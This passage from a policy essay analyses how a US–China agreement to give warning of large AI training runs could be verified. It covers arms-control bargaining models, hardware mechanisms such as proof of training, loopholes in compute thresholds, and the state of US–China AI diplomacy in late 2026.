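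Neither number came from a technical expert. Each inspection would have reassured one side and given it a chance to spy on the other, and each government had made a political judgement about how much doubt it could live with. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think that this conflict explains most failures of arms control. Their argument goes like this:

1. Arming is expensive, and states do it largely to strengthen their position in disputes. Two states could negotiate the outcome that arming would have produced and save the money.
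2. Fear of secret cheating doesn't explain why they rarely do so, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side look.
3. A workable deal must therefore be transparent enough for the other side to have a good chance of catching a cheat.
4. It must also be secure, which means that the monitoring can't give the other side too large a military advantage.
5. The same access often affects both. An inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.
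6. Where this conflict is severe, no amount of access satisfies both requirements, and the states go on arming.

The second premise needs the most care when applied to AI, because a state that opens all its declared data centres hasn't shown that it has no others. To prove that, it might have to open military sites and intelligence networks, which would sharpen the conflict in the fifth premise.

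Coe and Vaynman also express the argument as a mathematical model. If we leave out the discount that they apply to future gains, a state will keep to the deal when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret project succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a project that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the total value the deal saves the two states, which is also the most that one could offer the other for complying. G is what a successful cheat gains compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected profit.

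As an illustration with invented numbers, let λ be 0.1, S 20, G 80 and k 1. The expected profit from cheating is then 0.1 × 80 − 1 = 7. If spies and satellites alone give a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss is 0.19 × 20 = 3.8, which is less than the profit, so the state cheats. If monitors raise the chance of detection to 40%, the expected loss rises to 0.46 × 20 = 9.2 and the state complies.

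But the monitoring state has to be willing to keep the deal too. At a 40% chance of detection, it must give the other state at least 15.2 of the 20 to deter cheating, which leaves 4.8 for itself. If the monitors' access gave the monitoring state a military advantage worth more than 4.8, it would do better to break the deal and use the advantage. The model also understates the difficulty in one respect, because it assumes that monitoring never casts suspicion on an honest state.

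The historical evidence comes from three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. During the Cold War, most agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman document the Cold War negotiations and show that their main results still hold when both sides can arm. These cases are good evidence that the conflict can defeat an agreement, although Coe and Vaynman also found a few agreements that allowed inspections, in cases where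 the access revealed little beyond compliance.

A data centre falls between the easy and the hard cases. Daley borrows a comparison from Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A large cluster of AI chips is about as conspicuous as a silo but, like a fermenter, has many uses. To check a declared run, monitors might look at chip inventories, wiring, network traffic and the training itself. From this they could work out how quickly the state can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings do secret work.

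Even narrow reports can reveal a lot to a state that collects them for years. A series of signed totals could show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and a record of broken chips could show how reliable a country's computing is. The collecting state could also store the data and analyse it again later with better AI systems, so the inspected state has to consider what its reports might reveal in the future as well as what they reveal now.

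Daley therefore wants the monitoring to separate the proof of compliance from everything else, which the article calls "filterability". The inspected state should be able to check what the equipment collected, what the secretariat kept and what it passed on, because a promise by inspectors to ignore what they happen to see would not be enough. Engineers would also have to test how much leaks when the other side asks many questions and combines the answers with information from elsewhere.

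If a developer reported its computing total every day, the reports would show when it paused, restarted or began a new model. Confirming only once a quarter that it had declared all its large runs would reveal much less, but a hidden 96-day run could be nearly finished before the next confirmation was due. A monitor in the data centre could avoid this trade-off by keeping the daily totals inside and sending out an alarm only when an undeclared run approached the threshold. The guard processors and guarded rooms described earlier work roughly this way. According to Daley, researchers have measured and reduced information leaks of this kind in six narrow verification tasks, but it remains a conjecture that anyone could do so for a whole agreement against a hostile state. The agreement also could not control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

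### How much doubt a government will accept

If Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification is right, better equipment would not have settled the 1963 argument over a nuclear test ban. Daley draws on it to argue that science limits the range of reasonable opinions about whether verification is adequate, and that politicians choose within that range. One dispute was over muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice. Opponents of a ban assumed favourable geology and flawless construction, and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters emphasised how hard it would be to cheat this way and what would happen to a state that was caught.

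Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role than Gallagher does. In their view, hawks have an argument only because governments refuse the intrusive monitoring that might satisfy them. If they are right, monitors that leak less should make agreement on AI much easier, whereas Gallagher's account implies that opponents who lose one technical argument will look for another. The 1963 talks fit both accounts, so we can't use them to decide which outcome to expect.

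The United States and China would have to decide in their agreement how large an undeclared run the monitors must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon. An opponent could ask for a 99% chance of detecting any run above the threshold within a week. Meeting this seemingly technical requirement might take inspectors whom neither military would admit. Daley describes the result as a loop in which a state that fears spying restricts access, its rival becomes more doubtful and demands more access, and the fear of spying grows.

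To slow this down, Daley proposes that a panel trusted by both sides test ways of cheating under conditions agreed beforehand. The panel would publish its conclusions with ranges of uncertainty and keep the methods secret. This would help governments that want an agreement to answer exaggerated objections at home, but it would do little for a government that distrusts the panel.

### Whose keys the chips carry

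The agreement would be easier to verify if the chips could sign reliable reports, but both states would then depend on the companies that make the chips. Ansari notes that TSMC of Taiwan dominated production of the most advanced processors as of 2023, and that Samsung and Intel were the only other manufacturers. Fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make even the previous generation.

Since the maker also installs the root keys, a chip's signature is most convincing to the side that made the chip. If American data centres sent China reports signed by NVIDIA chips, China would be relying on keys from a company that must obey American law. The United States would have the same problem with reports from Chinese chips in Chinese data centres. It could trust NVIDIA chips in China more, but the Chinese authorities have already questioned whether those chips are secure.

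Ansari is less worried about a state altering individual chips in a laboratory, because altering thousands this way would be implausibly expensive. Sabotage in the design or at the factory is a greater danger because it affects every chip in a production run. Opening random samples does little to detect it, since examiners who miss the flaw in the first chip will probably miss it in the others.

One option, proposed by Cankaya, is to use separate monitors instead of relying on the chips' own reports. This removes the chip maker from the most sensitive part of the arrangement but requires guarding every monitored building.

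Export controls complicate the problem. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced NVIDIA chip China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thought China was probably many years behind. Ansari found disagreement on this point. One analyst places Chinese manufacturing generations behind in key areas, while another describes Chinese chips as close to recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own industry. If that is happening, the controls are reducing the number of chips in China whose signatures Washington has reason to trust and increasing the number of factories it has to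 watch.

### The years it takes to replace chips

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI by how close they were to deployment as of April 2026. The four grades were "currently deployable", "near-term" (engineers know how to build it), "requires R&D" (plausible, but nobody has a working prototype) and "speculative". Ansari also considered which mechanisms suited domestic rules, agreements between two states, a treaty with many members, and voluntary schemes. The first six mechanisms in this table form the core of what a treaty would need, and the seventh would be useful mainly for a treaty.

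| Mechanism | Readiness |
| --- | --- |
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Controls on chip factories and their equipment | Currently deployable in part |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Proof of how a developer trained a model | Requires R&D |
| Signed claims from a guard processor | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches inside the chip | Requires R&D |
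| Training that starts only after several governments sign | Speculative |

Proof of training would be the most useful of these for the agreement between the United States and China, because it would show what a declared run consisted of. In the version that Ansari describes, by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, it would work like this:

1. The chips save a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals during training.
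2. They calculate a hash of each copy and store it or send it to a server that the verifier trusts, so that the developer can't rewrite the history afterwards.
3. Inspectors choose some of the chips and examine their records.
4. A neutral cluster, trusted by both sides, repeats part of the training from one saved copy and checks that it arrives at the next.

Researchers have not yet shown that such a protocol is secure against a developer that tries to forge the history.

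Ansari takes estimates of how long the work would take from an earlier study by Aarne and colleagues. Leading chip companies would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop features like these, and it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A few friendly countries still dominate chip making and could insist on the features, but Ansari expects their dominance to end around 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and around 2036 on optimistic ones. If development began at the start of 2027, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. That would be too late on the pessimistic assumptions, and would leave between one and about four years on the optimistic ones.

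These dates are rough. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than they admit. At least one of Ansari's reasons, the lack of sealed computing across several GPUs, is already out of date, though the newer systems are still far from covering a whole training run.

The end of this period would also matter less to two states that both wanted an agreement. China could order its own manufacturers to add a feature, and wouldn't need pressure from Taiwan or the Netherlands. But it would have difficulty showing Washington that every Chinese factory had obeyed.

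The two states could also begin without new chips, since an agreement that only gives warning of cheating needs no off-switches. They could use inspections, chip registries and power readings for the first years, and add network taps as engineers proved that they worked. These early checks would miss some cheating, but they would give each side experience of the other's behaviour before it had to rely on more delicate methods.

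### What a computing threshold misses

The agreement assumes that a dangerous model requires a large training run and that a large run is hard to hide. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one case, the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. If each weight takes two bytes, sending 10 billion weights every 38 minutes requires about 70 megabits a second, which many office connections can handle. A model with a trillion weights would need 7 gigabits a second, still far less than the links inside a data centre carry.

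A state could therefore divide our 30,000 chips among ten buildings. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, each building would use 4.5 megawatts. Buildings of that size would be hard to pick out by satellite among ordinary warehouses and offices, and because they would exchange data infrequently, their network traffic might not show the pattern that normally reveals training. Ansari cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of the world's networks.

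That conclusion goes too far for this agreement. Dividing the run doesn't reduce the number of chips, and 30,000 chips missing from an inventory should be noticeable wherever they are. Using ten buildings also means that more staff know what is going on. Ansari acknowledges that it is unclear whether scattered training can keep up with the most advanced models. Scattering the training makes good chip registers more important and makes satellite images and network monitoring less useful.

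Better algorithms are a harder problem, because they can make a small run as dangerous as a large one used to be. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a run just below 10²⁶ FLOP could produce a model that would once have taken 8 × 10²⁶. The states could lower the threshold, but the largest runs are also growing. Ansari gives a doubling time of about six months for the computing in leading models, which would multiply it by 64 over three years. A threshold that covered a few runs at the start would then cover many, and monitoring each additional run would expose more secrets. The two states would have to renegotiate the threshold regularly, and at each review one of them might gain from delay.

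Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari cites, list four ways to improve a model without a large new training run:

- Train an existing model a little further, which usually takes less than 1% of the original computing.
- Use a large model to teach a smaller one, a method known as distillation.
- Train a model below the threshold and enlarge it afterwards.
- Let a finished model spend more computing on each answer.

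These loopholes do less damage to an agreement about warning than to a cap. If a developer declares a large model and uses it to teach a small one, the declaration has already warned the other side. The agreement fails if the large model came from somewhere else, for example through published or stolen weights. It also fails if a model gains a new ability by running longer on each problem, since there is then no training run to declare. For this reason, Daley accepts that training compute is a temporary indicator, but defends it because a large run still needs chips, power and coordination that monitors can see before the model is complete.

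### When a state expects to win

A state might refuse the agreement even if the monitors were perfect. Daley points out that warning is most attractive when neither side believes that a small lead would last, because each then fears a surprise that could force it into a costly emergency effort to catch up. A state that expects a lead in AI to give it a lasting and decisive advantage has a reason to hide its progress from its rival for as long as possible. It would gain little from giving warning, even though the state that is behind would welcome it.

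The model by Coe and Vaynman leads to the same result. Suppose the value of successful cheating, G, were 300 instead of 80, with the other numbers unchanged. The expected profit from cheating would rise to 0.1 × 300 − 1 = 29. Even if the monitors caught every cheat, the expected loss could not exceed 20, the whole value of the deal, so no improvement in monitoring could make the deal hold.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defence think tank, objects more broadly that arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology in which states compete over computing, factories, talent and energy. It also thinks that China gains when other countries slow down while China tries to speed up. This is a serious objection to a treaty that limits models, but it applies less to an agreement that lets both sides continue at full speed. Even under such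 an agreement, a country that gets ahead by organising its industry better would have to show its rival something of how it did so.

American policy leans towards protecting the country's lead in AI. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He doesn't necessarily expect a decisive victory, and nobody can show in advance whether a lead would last. Daley's bargain depends on both governments being unsure that they would win. A government that became confident of winning would have a reason to leave, so the agreement would need consequences that took effect quickly, such as extra inspections or the loss of access to the other country's market.

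### What the two governments had agreed by December 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After their September meeting in Washington, the White House announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

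The channel was not yet working in mid-November. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed the emergency mechanism in September, and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the commitment more cautiously than the White House did, as an agreement in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, with its scope still unclear.

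On 15 November the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, in which the United States and nine other countries promise to protect the supply chains behind AI. They will cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and protect ports, energy and computer networks. The other signatories are the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All ten countries belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that began in December 2025 to make its members less dependent on suppliers who could put pressure on them.

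Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, answered that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groups and divisions along ideological lines. The State Department had said when Pax Silica began that it wasn't meant to isolate any country. The members could together build a shared chip register, which a later agreement with China would need. But the ten signatories don't include Taiwan, where TSMC is based, or the Netherlands, home of the main supplier of advanced chip-making machines. China would also have little reason to trust a register compiled by a group that excludes it.

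The Commerce Department announced its rule on foreign data centres the next day, 16 November, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Three days later, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance. A White House briefing on 20 November is better evidence, because Trump himself announced there that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report published by WGCU, adds that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

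Chinese accounts are even less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that the Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting doesn't describe any particular safety mechanism.

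Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The promise would be one of the hardest to check, because a verifier would have to examine the software inside weapons and command systems, where access reveals the most.

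In Shenzhen, Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. This makes American support for an international inspectorate unlikely while he is in office. An agreement with China alone remains possible, since he announced the joint guardrails a day later.

None of the published accounts of these agreements mentions verification. The incident channel, once it works, will depend on each government to report its own accidents. A state could report every accident honestly and still hide a training run. Bessent's plans for the Shenzhen talks included sharing ways of testing advanced AI systems, which is the closest either government has come to verification. It is unclear from reports of the meeting whether the leaders agreed to this.

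The two leaders were next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that one test of these summits is whether the leaders' agreements turn into working arrangements. Joint technical tests would be a modest start, and neither side would have to open a working data centre. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. For AI, Daley wants much shorter rounds, which could start as unofficial exercises. Each country's engineers would test the same monitors and compare what the monitors detect and what information they leak.
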